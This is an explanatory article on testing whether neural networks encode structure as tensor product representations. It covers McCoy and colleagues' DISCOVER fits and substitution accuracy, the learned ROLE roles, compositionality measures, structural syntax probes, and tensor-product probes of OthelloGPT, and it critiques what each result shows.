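Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for the parts of a representation, but these don't show how the network combines them. To test a hypothesis about that, researchers build vectors that combine parts in the hypothesized way, fit them to the network's own vectors, and check whether the network still gives the right output when these vectors replace its own. The usual hypothesis is that the network uses a tensor product representation, which Paul Smolensky introduced in the late 1980s to show how neural networks could encode symbolic structures.

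### Binding, summing and unbinding

A tensor product representation (TPR) addresses the binding problem by giving every role a vector, as well as every filler. It binds a filler f to a role r with their outer product, f ⊗ r, which is a table of every entry of f multiplied by every entry of r. The code for a whole structure is the sum of these tables:

T = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take the vectors from the first section for "cats", (2, 0, 1), and "dogs", (1, 3, 0). Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (1, 1), and leave out the verb. For "cats chase dogs", the tables are:

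| | cats ⊗ subject | dogs ⊗ object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 3, 1 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Row 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |

For "dogs chase cats", the rows of the sum are (3, 2), (3, 0) and (1, 1), so the two sentences now have different codes.

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role using a vector whose dot product is 1 with that role and 0 with every other role. For the subject, this vector is (1, −1). Its dot products with the three rows of the summed table are 3 − 1 = 2, 3 − 3 = 0 and 1 − 0 = 1, which gives (2, 0, 1), or "cats". For the object, the vector is (0, 1), which picks out the second column, (1, 3, 0), or "dogs". Both results are weighted sums of the table's entries, so a linear probe could compute them.

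Unbinding is exact for every role if no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many role dimensions as roles. With fewer dimensions than roles, the fillers interfere, but *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) notes that unbinding can still be accurate in practice. Hinton and colleagues' separate groups of units for agent and patient correspond to the role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), which give each role its own column.

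A trained network is unlikely to lay out such a table directly across its units. Researchers therefore test for a more general form, WT + b, where W is a matrix that maps the entries of T to a vector of the right length and b is a constant vector. This allows the network to rotate or stretch the code. Other well-known schemes for encoding structures in vectors are also special cases of this form, so a good fit can't show which scheme a network uses.

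### Fitting role schemes to a network

In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested this hypothesis on networks in which an encoder turns a list into a single vector and a decoder produces the output from that vector. Their method, later named DISCOVER, has four steps.

1. Choose a role scheme, which assigns a role to every item in the list.
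2. Fit the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b, so that WT + b is as close as possible to the encoder's vector for each training list. The measure of closeness is the mean squared error.
3. Give the fitted vectors for new lists to the network's decoder, without retraining it.
4. Count how often the decoder produces the entire correct output. This share is the substitution accuracy.

A probe predicts one property from a vector, whereas DISCOVER approximates the whole vector from a description of the input. Substitution accuracy then measures how often the decoder produces the correct output when given the approximated vector in place of the original.

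The main role schemes assign these roles to the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C | Roles for lists of up to six letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right | First | Second | Third | Fourth | 6 |
| Right-to-left | Fourth from last | Third from last | Second from last | Last | 6 |
| Bidirectional | (0, 3) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | 21 |
| Neighbours | Edge, M | Q, Z | M, C | Z, edge | 729 |
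| Bag of words | Present | Present | Present | Present | 1 |

A letter's bidirectional role is the number of letters before it and the number after it. Its neighbour role is what comes immediately before and after it. Each neighbour can be one of 26 letters or the edge of the list, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 neighbour roles. Bag-of-words roles ignore order because every letter has the same role.

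In the 2018 experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks on lists of one to six digits. The tasks were to copy the list, reverse it, sort it, or interleave it by taking digits alternately from the left and right ends. These are the average substitution accuracies over five networks per task, in per cent:

| Task | Left-to-right | Right-to-left | Bidirectional | Neighbours | Bag of words |
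|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 87 | 11 | 99 | 28 | 0 |
| Reverse | 6 | 99 | 100 | 18 | 0 |
| Interleave | 27 | 18 | 99 | 63 | 0 |
| Sort | 90 | 90 | 92 | 88 | 89 |

The results match what each task requires. A network that reverses a list has to output the last digit first, so it makes sense that positions counted from the right fit best. For sorting, which doesn't depend on the original order, bag-of-words roles fit almost as well as any others.

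McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2026 with letters and four architectures: MLPs, recurrent networks, transformers, and transformers whose decoder could use only the vector at the first position. They trained ten networks for each combination of architecture and task. For recurrent networks that reversed lists, bidirectional roles reached at least 99.98% in all ten networks. Across copying, reversing and interleaving, the lowest average for any architecture was 97.3%. Bag-of-words roles always fitted poorly on these three tasks, but again fitted reasonably well on sorting.

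The 729 neighbour roles did worse than the 21 bidirectional ones in every combination that depended on order, even though a scheme with more roles has more weights to fit and might score higher for that reason alone. The comparison is slightly unfair to the neighbour roles because they can't always identify a list. For example, A A B A A A and A A A B A A contain the same letters with the same neighbours. Left-to-right and right-to-left roles provide a cleaner comparison because both identify every list and have six roles each. On the reversed digits, left-to-right roles scored 6% and right-to-left roles scored 99%.

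A good fit shows that the role scheme includes enough information for the decoder, but the network may use a simpler scheme. For example, bidirectional roles are equivalent to left-to-right roles when all roles with the same number of letters on their left share a vector. This explains how bidirectional roles could score 92% on sorting, where input order is irrelevant. To find out which distinctions the network uses, researchers would have to merge roles until the accuracy fell.

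The method can also fail to find a role scheme that fits well, as it did for one type of network in the 2018 study that read and wrote lists in both directions at once. This network got only 83% of its lists right, so it may not have learned a consistent code for order.

### Reading a sentence from its full stop

Language models are harder to test because they produce a vector for every token rather than one for the whole input. McCoy and colleagues hypothesised that the vector at a full stop encodes the sentence before it. They tested this at five layers in each of seven models, including GPT-2 XL from 2019 and Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS-20B from 2025.

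The inputs were lists of three to five nouns, simple sentences like "The spy helped the poet", and more complex sentences, some with two clauses or a passive verb. McCoy and colleagues trained a new decoder for each layer and type of input to reconstruct the text from the full stop's vector. The decoders reconstructed every simple sentence in the test set, and typically reconstructed more than 85% of lists and more than 50% of complex sentences exactly.

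They then gave the same decoders the fitted vectors. Roles for subject, verb and object worked perfectly on simple sentences. On lists, 12 bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors, and much better than 301 roles based on the preceding word. On complex sentences, bidirectional roles did better than roles based on grammar, even with decoders trained to produce the sentence's syntax tree. This suggests that the full stop's vector mainly encodes word order.

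The decoder is a six-layer transformer with about 75 million weights in its layers, which makes it far more powerful than an ordinary probe. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof also implies that the last token's vector almost surely determines the whole text. The decoder's success therefore shows that a large network can learn to extract the words from the full stop's vector, but not that the language model ever does so.

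Comparisons between role schemes are more informative because they use the same decoder. The decoder wasn't trained on fitted vectors, so it can't have learned to interpret each scheme separately. But much of the real vector may not affect the decoder's output, in which case the fitted vector only has to match the part that does. Repeating the analysis on language models with random weights would be a useful further check, since their attention layers also mix information about words and positions.

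### Approximations that work better than the originals

The decoders often did better with fitted vectors than with real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the decoder reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from the real vectors and 96% from vectors fitted with bidirectional roles. This is surprising because the decoder had been trained only on real vectors.

McCoy and colleagues argue that the real vectors have an imperfect TPR structure, that the decoder learns to rely on it, and that the fitted vectors contain a cleaner version of it. They take this as support for limitivism, the view that neural networks approach symbolic systems in the limit but implement them only approximately in practice.

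This reading is plausible, but the result doesn't show how much of the vector has TPR structure. Suppose one number in a vector is the sum of two terms. The first is +1 if the spy is the subject and −1 if the spy is the object. The second is unrelated content, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. A decoder that uses the number's sign will be right 69% of the time. The fitted vector depends only on the roles and fillers, so fitting averages out the unrelated content and leaves +1 or −1. The same decoder is right every time on the fitted vector, even though the role accounts for only 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the original number's variance.

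The rest of the vector could encode what the sentence means or which words are likely to come next, rather than being a flawed version of symbolic structure. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the departures from symbolic structure may give networks useful abilities.

The example also shows why substitution accuracy alone can't establish that two vectors are equivalent. If a decoder decodes a sentence incorrectly from the original vector but correctly from the fitted one, the fitted vector has not reproduced the original. A stricter test would check whether the decoder makes the same mistakes with both vectors.

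### Replacing the vectors in GPT-OSS

To avoid relying on a separate decoder, McCoy and colleagues also tested whether GPT-OSS itself could work from fitted vectors. They gave it six tasks:

| Task | What GPT-OSS has to do | Bidirectional roles | Task-specific roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Work out 7 + −6 × 3 | 94 | 185 |
| Syllogisms | Choose the first valid conclusion from a list of four | 1,956 | 1,772 |
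| Code execution | Predict the output of a short Python program | 1,329 | 3,771 |
| Passivization | Turn "The spy helped the poet" into the passive | 993 | 1,130 |
| Tense | Put a past-tense sentence into the present | 993 | 1,130 |
| Questions | Turn a statement into a yes/no question | 1,038 | 1,283 |

GPT-OSS normally got 76% of the syllogisms right, 94% of the passives, and over 96% on each of the other tasks. McCoy and colleagues fitted one TPR model per layer and used these models to replace the vectors of every token that could vary between prompts, at all 25 layers. They left the vectors of the instructions and worked examples unchanged. GPT-OSS then generated its answer with the substitutes in place.

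The best scheme treated each token's vector as a TPR of that token and all the tokens before it. Each role combined the encoded token's position in the task with the position of the token whose vector encoded it. In "The spy helped the poet", for example, the vector at "poet" contained "spy" with the role "subject noun, as encoded at the object noun". With these roles, average accuracy was within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-OSS's normal accuracy on every task.

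This is stronger evidence than the results for full stops, because GPT-OSS had to use the fitted vectors for its own task. But it is a weaker test of whether a single vector binds several words to roles. The replacement vectors stay in their original order, and GPT-OSS's attention mechanism tracks their positions separately, so the model doesn't have to recover word order from any one vector. In code execution, 99 task-specific roles that encoded only the current token slightly outperformed 1,329 bidirectional roles that included all the earlier tokens.

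The researchers also assign the task-specific roles using their own parsing rules, so the roles already include part of the analysis of the input. This is legitimate for testing whether GPT-OSS can use such roles, but it doesn't explain how GPT-OSS identifies "spy" as the subject.

### Editing one role or filler at a time

If a vector is a sum of filler–role pairs, it should be possible to replace one pair and leave the others alone. For a network's vector h and left-to-right roles, changing the list Q M Z to Q M U means computing

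h(Q M Z) − W(f_Z ⊗ r₃) + W(f_U ⊗ r₃),

which should be close to h(Q M U). The constant b cancels out. Such an edit can change every number in the vector.

McCoy and colleagues found that these edits almost always had the intended effect in the networks that processed letter lists. In GPT-OSS, they tested 31 types of edit, with 100 examples of each, and the edits succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. Here are some of the results:

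| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Change a number in an arithmetic problem | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Change which function the code calls | 95% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective from the object to the subject | 98.0% |
| Move a prepositional phrase from the object to the subject | 89.2% |
| Move a relative clause from the object to the subject | 95.8% |

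For example, changing 3 to 8 in −2 + 3 × −4 should change the answer from −14 to −34. Most of the edits in the table did better than average, so some of the others must have done noticeably worse.

Edits to fillers worked almost as well when McCoy and colleagues changed only the edited token's vector, but edits to roles worked much less well unless they also changed the vectors of later tokens. This suggests that GPT-OSS stores a word's identity mainly at that word but spreads information about structure over many tokens. It also partly addresses the concern about word order, since moving an adjective changes its role without changing the order of the vectors.

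The edits might still change only an adjective's position in the sentence, rather than its grammatical role. To test this, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits like these, where "popular" is always the fifth word before the edit and the eighth word after it:

- "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
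- "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In grammatical terms, the first edit moves the adjective to the object and the second moves it away. If only word order mattered, each edit should also work on the other sentence. In sentences with prepositional phrases, edits worked on the matching sentence at least 94% of the time and on the other at most 7% of the time. With relative clauses, matching edits worked at least 98% of the time, but some mismatched edits also worked, up to 61% of the time. The edits therefore depend on grammatical structure, though the roles inside relative clauses seem less distinct.

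### Held-out combinations

A network could pass all the tests so far without combining roles and fillers systematically. It could have one vector for "cats as subject" and an unrelated vector for "cats as object", and add up the vectors for the pairs in a sentence. DISCOVER can reproduce this code if it has enough role and filler dimensions. For example, if each of 300 nouns has its own filler dimension and each of five positions has its own role dimension, then each of the 1,500 noun–position pairs has its own entry in T, and W can assign any vector to it.

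Leaving some combinations out of the fitting can distinguish the two kinds of code, as with the red triangles in the first section. Suppose the filler vectors have only two dimensions, with "dogs" at (1, 0) and "lions" at (0, 1). DISCOVER learns from sentences with all three words as subjects that "cats" lies halfway between "dogs" and "lions", at (1/2, 1/2). It can then predict the vector for "cats as object", which was left out of the fitting, by averaging the vectors for "dogs as object" and "lions as object". The prediction should be close if the network combines roles and fillers systematically, but not if each pair has an unrelated vector.

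McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning on networks whose structure they had chosen. One encoder computed a TPR, and the other assigned a random vector to each letter–position pair. They froze both encoders and trained decoders to copy the list, and both decoders did so with over 99% accuracy. DISCOVER fitted both codes well when it had seen every pair. On held-out pairs, it worked for the TPR code but failed completely for the random-vector code. High substitution accuracy on familiar pairs is therefore not evidence of systematic binding.

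For real networks, they compared the results with a generous baseline. Suppose a list contains n held-out pairs. DISCOVER might place all the familiar items correctly without information about how the held-out fillers combine with their roles. If the n remaining items are also known, the decoder has a 1/n! chance of guessing their order. This baseline is 100% for one held-out pair, so a single pair can't provide evidence of binding. It falls to 50% for two, 17% for three and 4% for four.

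DISCOVER clearly beat this baseline in all the networks that processed letter lists except the ordinary transformer on the interleaving task, although the results sometimes varied a lot between runs. For the full stops, the fitted vectors did much better than the baseline in all seven language models, except at the first layer in some cases. In GPT-OSS, they did so on every task except arithmetic.

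The results depended on preventing DISCOVER from giving each pair its own vector. McCoy and colleagues added a penalty that encourages DISCOVER to leave whole dimensions of the filler and role vectors unused. When they tuned this penalty on full stops, accuracy with five held-out pairs rose from 0% to between 86% and 90% in three language models. They tested the final version on other held-out pairs. This dependence doesn't undermine the positive results, because a penalty on DISCOVER's weights can't make unrelated vectors in the network predictable. But it means a failure may come from a poor choice of dimensions or penalty rather than from the network.

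The held-out tests still don't identify the roles. McCoy and colleagues mostly used fixed sentence templates so that withholding a word from a grammatical role also withheld it from the matching position. In these sentences, "subject" and "second word" pick out the same word, so the results show that the network binds words to roles systematically, but not which of the two roles it uses.

The results also don't show that the network itself can handle new combinations, because the researchers withheld pairs only from DISCOVER, not from the networks they were analysing. McCoy and colleagues point out that networks often do badly on familiar words in unfamiliar roles. In one study, networks that had seen "hedgehog" only as a subject often made mistakes when it was an object. This may be because training makes the vectors systematic only for the combinations it includes.

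### Learning the roles

DISCOVER can miss a systematic code if researchers don't think of the right role scheme. *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduces ROLE, a version that learns the roles. In ROLE, an LSTM reads the input and assigns each word a weighted mixture of 50 role vectors. Training encourages the LSTM to give nearly all the weight to one role per word.

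They tested it on a recurrent network trained on SCAN, a set of artificial commands. The network has to translate "jump opposite left", for example, into two left turns and a jump. It got 98.47% of new commands right. The substitution accuracies were:

| Roles | Substitution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Learned, with mixtures | 94.83% |
| Learned, with the top role chosen after training | 81.71% |
| Learned, with the TPR refitted to the top roles | 92.44% |
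| Neighbours | 44.00% |
| Bidirectional | 10.72% |
| Right-to-left | 6.96% |
| Left-to-right | 6.68% |
| Bag of words | 4.52% |
| Tree positions | 4.31% |

None of the hand-made schemes fitted well, so without learned roles, researchers might have concluded that the network had no role-filler structure. Some of the learned roles were easy to interpret. One occurred only with the word "and", and another only in commands containing "after". Others marked positions within each part of a command. Soulos and colleagues wrote rules for assigning the roles, and these reproduced ROLE's choices for 98.7% of test commands.

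Learning the roles brings back the problem of probe capacity. The LSTM can use context when it assigns a role, so it may work out structure that the original network did not represent. For example, a role that occurs only in commands with "after" gives the decoder information about the whole command. Two results reduce this concern. The refitted version used only one of 50 fixed roles per word and still reached 92.44%. Soulos and colleagues also replaced words in the network's vectors by subtracting one filler–role pair and adding another, and the output usually changed as predicted, even after several successive replacements.

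Soulos and colleagues found much less structure when they applied ROLE to four older sentence encoders, which turn a sentence into a single vector. For InferSent, one of the four, ROLE's mean squared error was 0.000405, compared with 0.000434 for bag-of-words roles. For Skip-thought, bag-of-words roles fitted slightly better than the learned ones. They conclude that their results provide no evidence of compositional structure in these encoders.

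In their 2018 study, McCoy and colleagues found some sensitivity to structure in the same encoders. They trained classifiers on the real sentence vectors to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then gave the classifiers the fitted vectors. For the tree-based encoder SPINN, the classifier's predictions from the real and fitted vectors matched 76% of the time with tree roles and 58% with bag-of-words roles. On three other tasks, the role scheme made little difference. The results therefore depend on whether the task used to judge the vectors requires word order.

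### Measuring compositionality without fixed roles

DISCOVER assumes that outer products bind the parts. Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, proposed a measure that works with any rule for combining them. It requires a known breakdown of each input into parts, such as "red" and "square" for a red square. The researcher also chooses a distance δ and a composition rule, written *, such as addition. The measure then finds the vectors for the parts that come closest to reproducing the network's vectors when combined by this rule. If f(x) is the network's vector for the input x, and f̂(x) is the best combination of part vectors, the tree reconstruction error (TRE) over n inputs is

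TRE = (1/n) Σ δ(f(x), f̂(x)).

Suppose a network produces these vectors for coloured shapes:

| | Square | Circle |
|---|---|---|
| Red | (3, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Blue | (3, 3) | (1, 3) |

If the rule is addition, the part vectors can be (0, 1) for red, (0, 3) for blue, (3, 0) for square and (1, 0) for circle. These reproduce the table exactly, so the error is 0. If the vector for the blue circle were (1, 7) instead, no part vectors could reproduce all four vectors. The best fit would be off by 1 in the second entry of each vector, so the TRE would be 1 if δ is the squared distance.

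The composition rule has to be restricted. Andreas shows that if every input has a different breakdown into parts, some rule always gives zero error, because it can list the network's vector for each combination. DISCOVER has the same problem when roles are so specific that each one occurs in only one input.

A rule can also be too simple. Addition, for example, ignores the order of the parts. *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication* (2020) notes that researchers can learn the rule, for example as a linear transformation. A rule that multiplies the first part by one matrix and the second by another, then adds the results, can distinguish the two orders. For inputs with two parts, this rule is equivalent to a TPR with one role for each position.

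A low error is not enough on its own, since a network that produced the same vector for every input would have a TRE of 0. When Andreas tracked the error in image classifiers during training, it was low at first because the vectors hardly distinguished between inputs, then rose before falling again. During that fall, his estimate of how much information the vectors carried about the input also fell. The correlation between the error and this estimate was 0.70 across ten training runs.

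*Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) adds a control for networks whose vectors are easy to decompose whatever attributes are used. It divides the tree reconstruction error (TRE) for an image's real attributes by the TRE for randomly assigned ones. A ratio well below 1 means that the real attributes explain the vectors better than random ones do.

*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) applies a stricter version of Andreas's measure to phrases in language models. It takes the vectors for the parts from the model itself and fits only the composition rule. This tests whether the vector for a phrase is predictable from the model's own vectors for its parts, whereas Andreas's measure tests only whether suitable part vectors exist.

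## Probes with structure built in

DISCOVER builds structured vectors and compares them with a network's activation vectors. Researchers can also build the structure into the probe, so that it succeeds only if those vectors have a particular form. A high score is then evidence about the form of the representation as well as its content, as long as the probe's design rules out other forms, but some designs rule out much less than they seem to.

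### Syntax trees as distances

A dependency analysis links words to their heads, forming a tree with one word, the root, at the top. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". In this sentence, "store" is next to "was" but four links away from it in the tree, while "chef" is one link away.

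Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether a linear transformation of the activation vectors could turn tree distance into geometric distance. Their probe is a matrix B, which predicts the distance between words i and j as

d_B(i, j)² = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖².

Training adjusts B to minimise

Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} |d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j)²|,

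where d_T is the true tree distance and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Dividing by |s|² stops long sentences from dominating.

Squaring the distance lets the probe represent trees exactly. For "cats chase dogs", B could place "chase" at (0, 0), "cats" at (1, 0) and "dogs" at (0, 1). The squared distances match those in the tree, at 1 for each link and 2 between "cats" and "dogs". In "cats often chase dogs", "often" also attaches to "chase" and can take a third perpendicular direction. Without squaring, every two of the three dependents would have to lie on opposite sides of "chase", which is impossible.

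To recover a tree from the predicted distances, Hewitt and Manning find the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. They report the share of true links it contains and the rank correlation between predicted and true distances. These are some of their results on the Penn Treebank:

| Vectors or rule | Correct links | Distance correlation |
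|---|---|---|
| Link each word to the next | 48.9% | 0.58 |
| ELMo word embeddings | 26.8% | 0.44 |
| Embeddings averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7% | 0.61 |
| Random recurrent layer | 59.8% | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8% | 0.85 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% | 0.86 |

Almost half of the true links join neighbouring words, so a score of 50% would be little better than linking every word to the next. The random recurrent layer is the most useful comparison for ELMo, and training raises the score by about 17 points. B needs only 64 to 128 rows to do as well as a full matrix, so syntax takes up a small part of the space.

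A second probe predicts each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root, from the squared length of its transformed vector. With layer 16 of BERT-large, it identified the root of 90.1% of sentences, compared with 54.3% for ELMo's word embeddings.

Even perfect scores on both probes wouldn't show whether a model binds each noun to its role. In "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", both nouns are one link from the verb and two links from each other, so neither distance nor depth distinguishes the chaser from the chased. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) points out that squared distances are designed to represent whether a link is present, but not its type or direction. Its Polar Probe represents these too, using angles for the type.

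### What the tree probe's score depends on

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, kept the probe's distance function but trained it with a standard parsing loss. This loss is the total predicted length of the true tree minus the total predicted length of the minimum spanning tree, so it is zero whenever the two trees match. For "cats chase dogs", suppose the probe places the nouns on opposite sides of the verb, with a squared distance of 1 for each link and 4 between the nouns. The parsing loss is 0, but Hewitt and Manning's loss penalises the 4 because the nouns are 2 links apart in the true tree.

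On multilingual BERT, the parser found more correct links than the original probe in seven of nine languages, leading by 11.1 points in English. The original probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. Both had the same trainable weights, so these differences come from the training objective. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend scoring probes by correct links. That score can show whether a layer makes the links easy to read, but testing Hewitt and Manning's stricter claim, that the layer encodes the distance between every pair of words, requires checking all the distances.

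A high average can also hide failures on harder sentences. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, trained the tree-distance and Polar probes on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. Both probes became less accurate as the distance between linked words grew. In sentences like "The mouse quickly and silently moves", a distance of three words between subject and verb lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy also fell with depth in the syntax tree. Overall, the probes clearly beat a baseline that used distances between the raw activation vectors, with no trained matrix, but ten links below the root they did only about as well as that baseline.

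Unexpected words made little difference to accuracy. However, Diego-Simón and colleagues cite earlier evidence that such probes generalise poorly to "Jabberwocky" sentences, which replace real words with invented ones but keep the grammar. The findings are compatible, because an unexpected real word still has its usual part of speech and typical neighbours, and a probe may use both as clues.

### Othello and the choice of labels

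Board games are a convenient test for structured probes because a game's rules and moves determine the state of the board exactly, whereas linguists disagree about the right tree for some sentences. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer trained on 20 million transcripts of Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's discs. It predicts legal next moves almost perfectly, although its training data contains only lists of moves.

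In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that probes could read the board from OthelloGPT's activations, but nonlinear probes seemed necessary. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in 2023 that linear probes work if each piece is labeled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

The choice of labels matters because the player to move changes from turn to turn. Suppose a layer records m = 1 for an own disc on some square and m = −1 for an opponent's disc, and also records t = 1 when black is to move and t = −1 when white is. The disc is black in two cases:

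| | Black to move (t = 1) | White to move (t = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Own disc (m = 1) | Black | White |
| Opponent's disc (m = −1) | White | Black |

A linear probe can't learn this pattern, in which opposite corners match. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t and get every case right. Its success would correctly show that the colour is decodable, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network has a nonlinear code for the board. When a linear probe fails, it is worth trying other labels before adding hidden layers.

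### A probe made of squares and colours

The linear probes for OthelloGPT use a separate direction for each of three labels (empty, own and opponent's) on each of 64 squares, or 192 directions in total. Nothing in the probes connects an own disc on C3 with an own disc on C4. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) built a probe that connects them. It treats the squares as roles and the labels, which they call colours, as fillers.

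The probe first maps the activation vector h to a table T with d_r rows and d_f columns, using a learned linear map M. It then scores colour c on square s as

score(s, c) = r_sᵀ T f_c, with T = M(h),

where r_s is a learned vector for the square and f_c is one for the colour. A softmax turns the three scores for each square into probabilities.

Suppose a board has two squares with role vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the three colours have the directions from the first section, 120° apart. If the first square holds a disc labelled "own" and the second is empty, the first row of T is the vector for "own" and the second row is the vector for "empty". The scores for the first square are then 1 for "own" and −1/2 for each of the other colours.

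Lee and colleagues also tried a trilinear probe, which replaces r_s with one vector for the square's row and another for its column. On OthelloGPT's 512-dimensional activation vectors, the linear probes were 99% accurate, as was a bilinear probe with 52 role dimensions and two filler dimensions. A trilinear probe with 8 × 8 × 2 dimensions was also nearly perfect.

### Counting what the factorisation rules out

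Every score from these probes is a weighted sum of the activations. For the bilinear probe, the weights for colour c on square s are

w̃(s, c) = Mᵀ vec(r_s f_cᵀ),

where vec writes a table as one long vector. A tensor product probe is therefore a linear probe with restrictions on its directions. Matching the accuracy of ordinary linear probes is informative only if those restrictions are tight.

Lee and colleagues report that the bilinear probe has 56,582 parameters, or 57.5% of the linear probes' 98,304. However, a third of the linear parameters are redundant. A softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so adding the same vector to all three directions for a square doesn't change the probabilities. Subtracting the "empty" direction from all three leaves only two to learn per square, which makes 128 directions with 512 weights each, or 65,536 parameters. Lee and colleagues mention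 the redundancy in an appendix but don't correct the comparison. The last column below does so:

| Probe | Parameters | Share of 98,304 | Share of 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, as trained | 98,304 | 100% | 150% |
| Linear, without redundancy | 65,536 | 67% | 100% |
| Bilinear, 52 × 2 | 56,582 | 58% | 86% |
| Trilinear, 8 × 8 × 2 | 65,670 | 67% | 100.2% |

The trilinear probe can reproduce any set of linear probes, as explained in the same appendix, so its structure doesn't rule any of them out. If each row and each column of the board gets its own perpendicular direction, two entries of T are used only for each square, and M can connect those entries to any two directions in the activation space. The same argument applies to a bilinear probe with 64 role dimensions.

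With 52 role dimensions, the bilinear probe is mildly restricted. Joining the two directions for each square end to end gives 64 lists of 1,024 numbers, which must all be weighted sums of the same 52 lists. This restriction comes entirely from the number of role dimensions. Two filler dimensions are always enough for three colours because the softmax uses only two differences between the colours' logits.

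Lee and colleagues found that the probe needs at least two filler dimensions, which follows from its use of a softmax. With one dimension, each colour has a single number, and its score is that number times a quantity that is the same for all three colours, so the colour with the middle number can never get the highest score. Lee and colleagues take the result as a sign that the role vectors alone don't account for the probe's accuracy, but the probe would need at least two dimensions whatever OthelloGPT represents.

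One of their controls shows that the probe's accuracy alone establishes little. They gave each of the 192 square–colour pairs its own random vector and encoded real board positions by summing the vectors for the 64 squares. This code has no shared component for "own" or "empty", but a tensor product probe trained on it was also 99% accurate.

### Recovering the linear probes

Lee and colleagues next compared the directions w̃(s, c) with those of separately trained linear probes. With 64 role dimensions, they matched almost perfectly, as expected, since the probe can then express any linear solution. With 56, the cosine similarities were still high.

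But high cosines don't require much shared structure. Suppose the 64 lists of numbers were perpendicular vectors of equal length, so the squares had nothing in common. The best 56-dimensional approximation would still keep 56/64 of the vectors' total squared length, so a typical cosine would be √(56/64), or about 0.94. The cosines would have to exceed a reference value like this to count as evidence of structure.

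They also tested whether the tensor product probe was only exploiting low rank, by approximating the linear probes' weights with a truncated singular value decomposition, which keeps only the k strongest patterns in a matrix. At k = 80, the approximation had about as many parameters as the bilinear probe but was only 85% accurate. It needed k = 120 to reach 99%. They conclude that the tensor product probe captures structure beyond low rank.

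The comparison favours the tensor product probe in two ways. Its table has 52 × 2 = 104 entries, so its directions can span 104 dimensions, compared with 80 for the approximation. Lee and colleagues also trained the tensor product probe with its restriction in place, but compressed the linear probes only after training. Training linear probes with a rank limit of 104 from the start would be a fairer test.

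### Geometry and interventions

The geometry of the square vectors is better evidence of shared structure. Lee and colleagues took each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors r_s and found that about 60% were also neighbours on the board. The number of rows and columns between squares accounted for 54% of the variation in their cosine similarity for OthelloGPT, 24% for the code with random vectors, and 3% for a control with randomly coloured boards.

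These controls are essential because the probe's predictions don't determine the cosines. Multiplying all the square vectors by an invertible matrix and adjusting M to compensate can change the cosines but leaves every score the same. The geometry also depends on the number of dimensions. In the trilinear probe with 8 × 8 × 2 dimensions, the vectors for the eight rows were almost perpendicular, so nearby rows were no more alike than distant ones.

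With fewer dimensions, some squares must share directions. Sharing probably does less harm between neighbouring squares, which are often in the same state, and this could explain the 24% for random vectors. The rest of the 54% seems to come from OthelloGPT's activations. This part suggests that the network represents nearby squares similarly, but not that it has a separate component for colour. Comparing these results with those from an OthelloGPT with random weights would show whether the similarity comes from training.

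To test whether the directions affect OthelloGPT's moves, Lee and colleagues edited the board in its activations. To change square s from colour c to colour c′, they computed

ΔT = r_s(f_c′ − f_c)ᵀ,

mapped this change back to the activation space with the pseudoinverse of M, and added the result at every layer. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Errors fell almost to zero on 1,000 test positions, even when they combined several edits.

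But they searched over ten strengths for each edit, separately for every test position, so the results are for the best strength at each position. Edits with the ordinary linear probes also brought errors close to zero, so the interventions provide no evidence for the factorisation in particular. Lee and colleagues don't claim that OthelloGPT represents the board as a tensor product, only that its linear directions can be factorised in this way.

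Testing on held-out combinations would be more demanding. One could remove every example with an own disc on C3 from the probe's training data and then test the probe on such positions. A tensor product probe with few enough role dimensions could learn the vector for C3 from the square's other two states and the vector for "own" from other squares. Separate linear probes would have no examples from which to learn the "own" label on C3.

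### One tensor product, several methods

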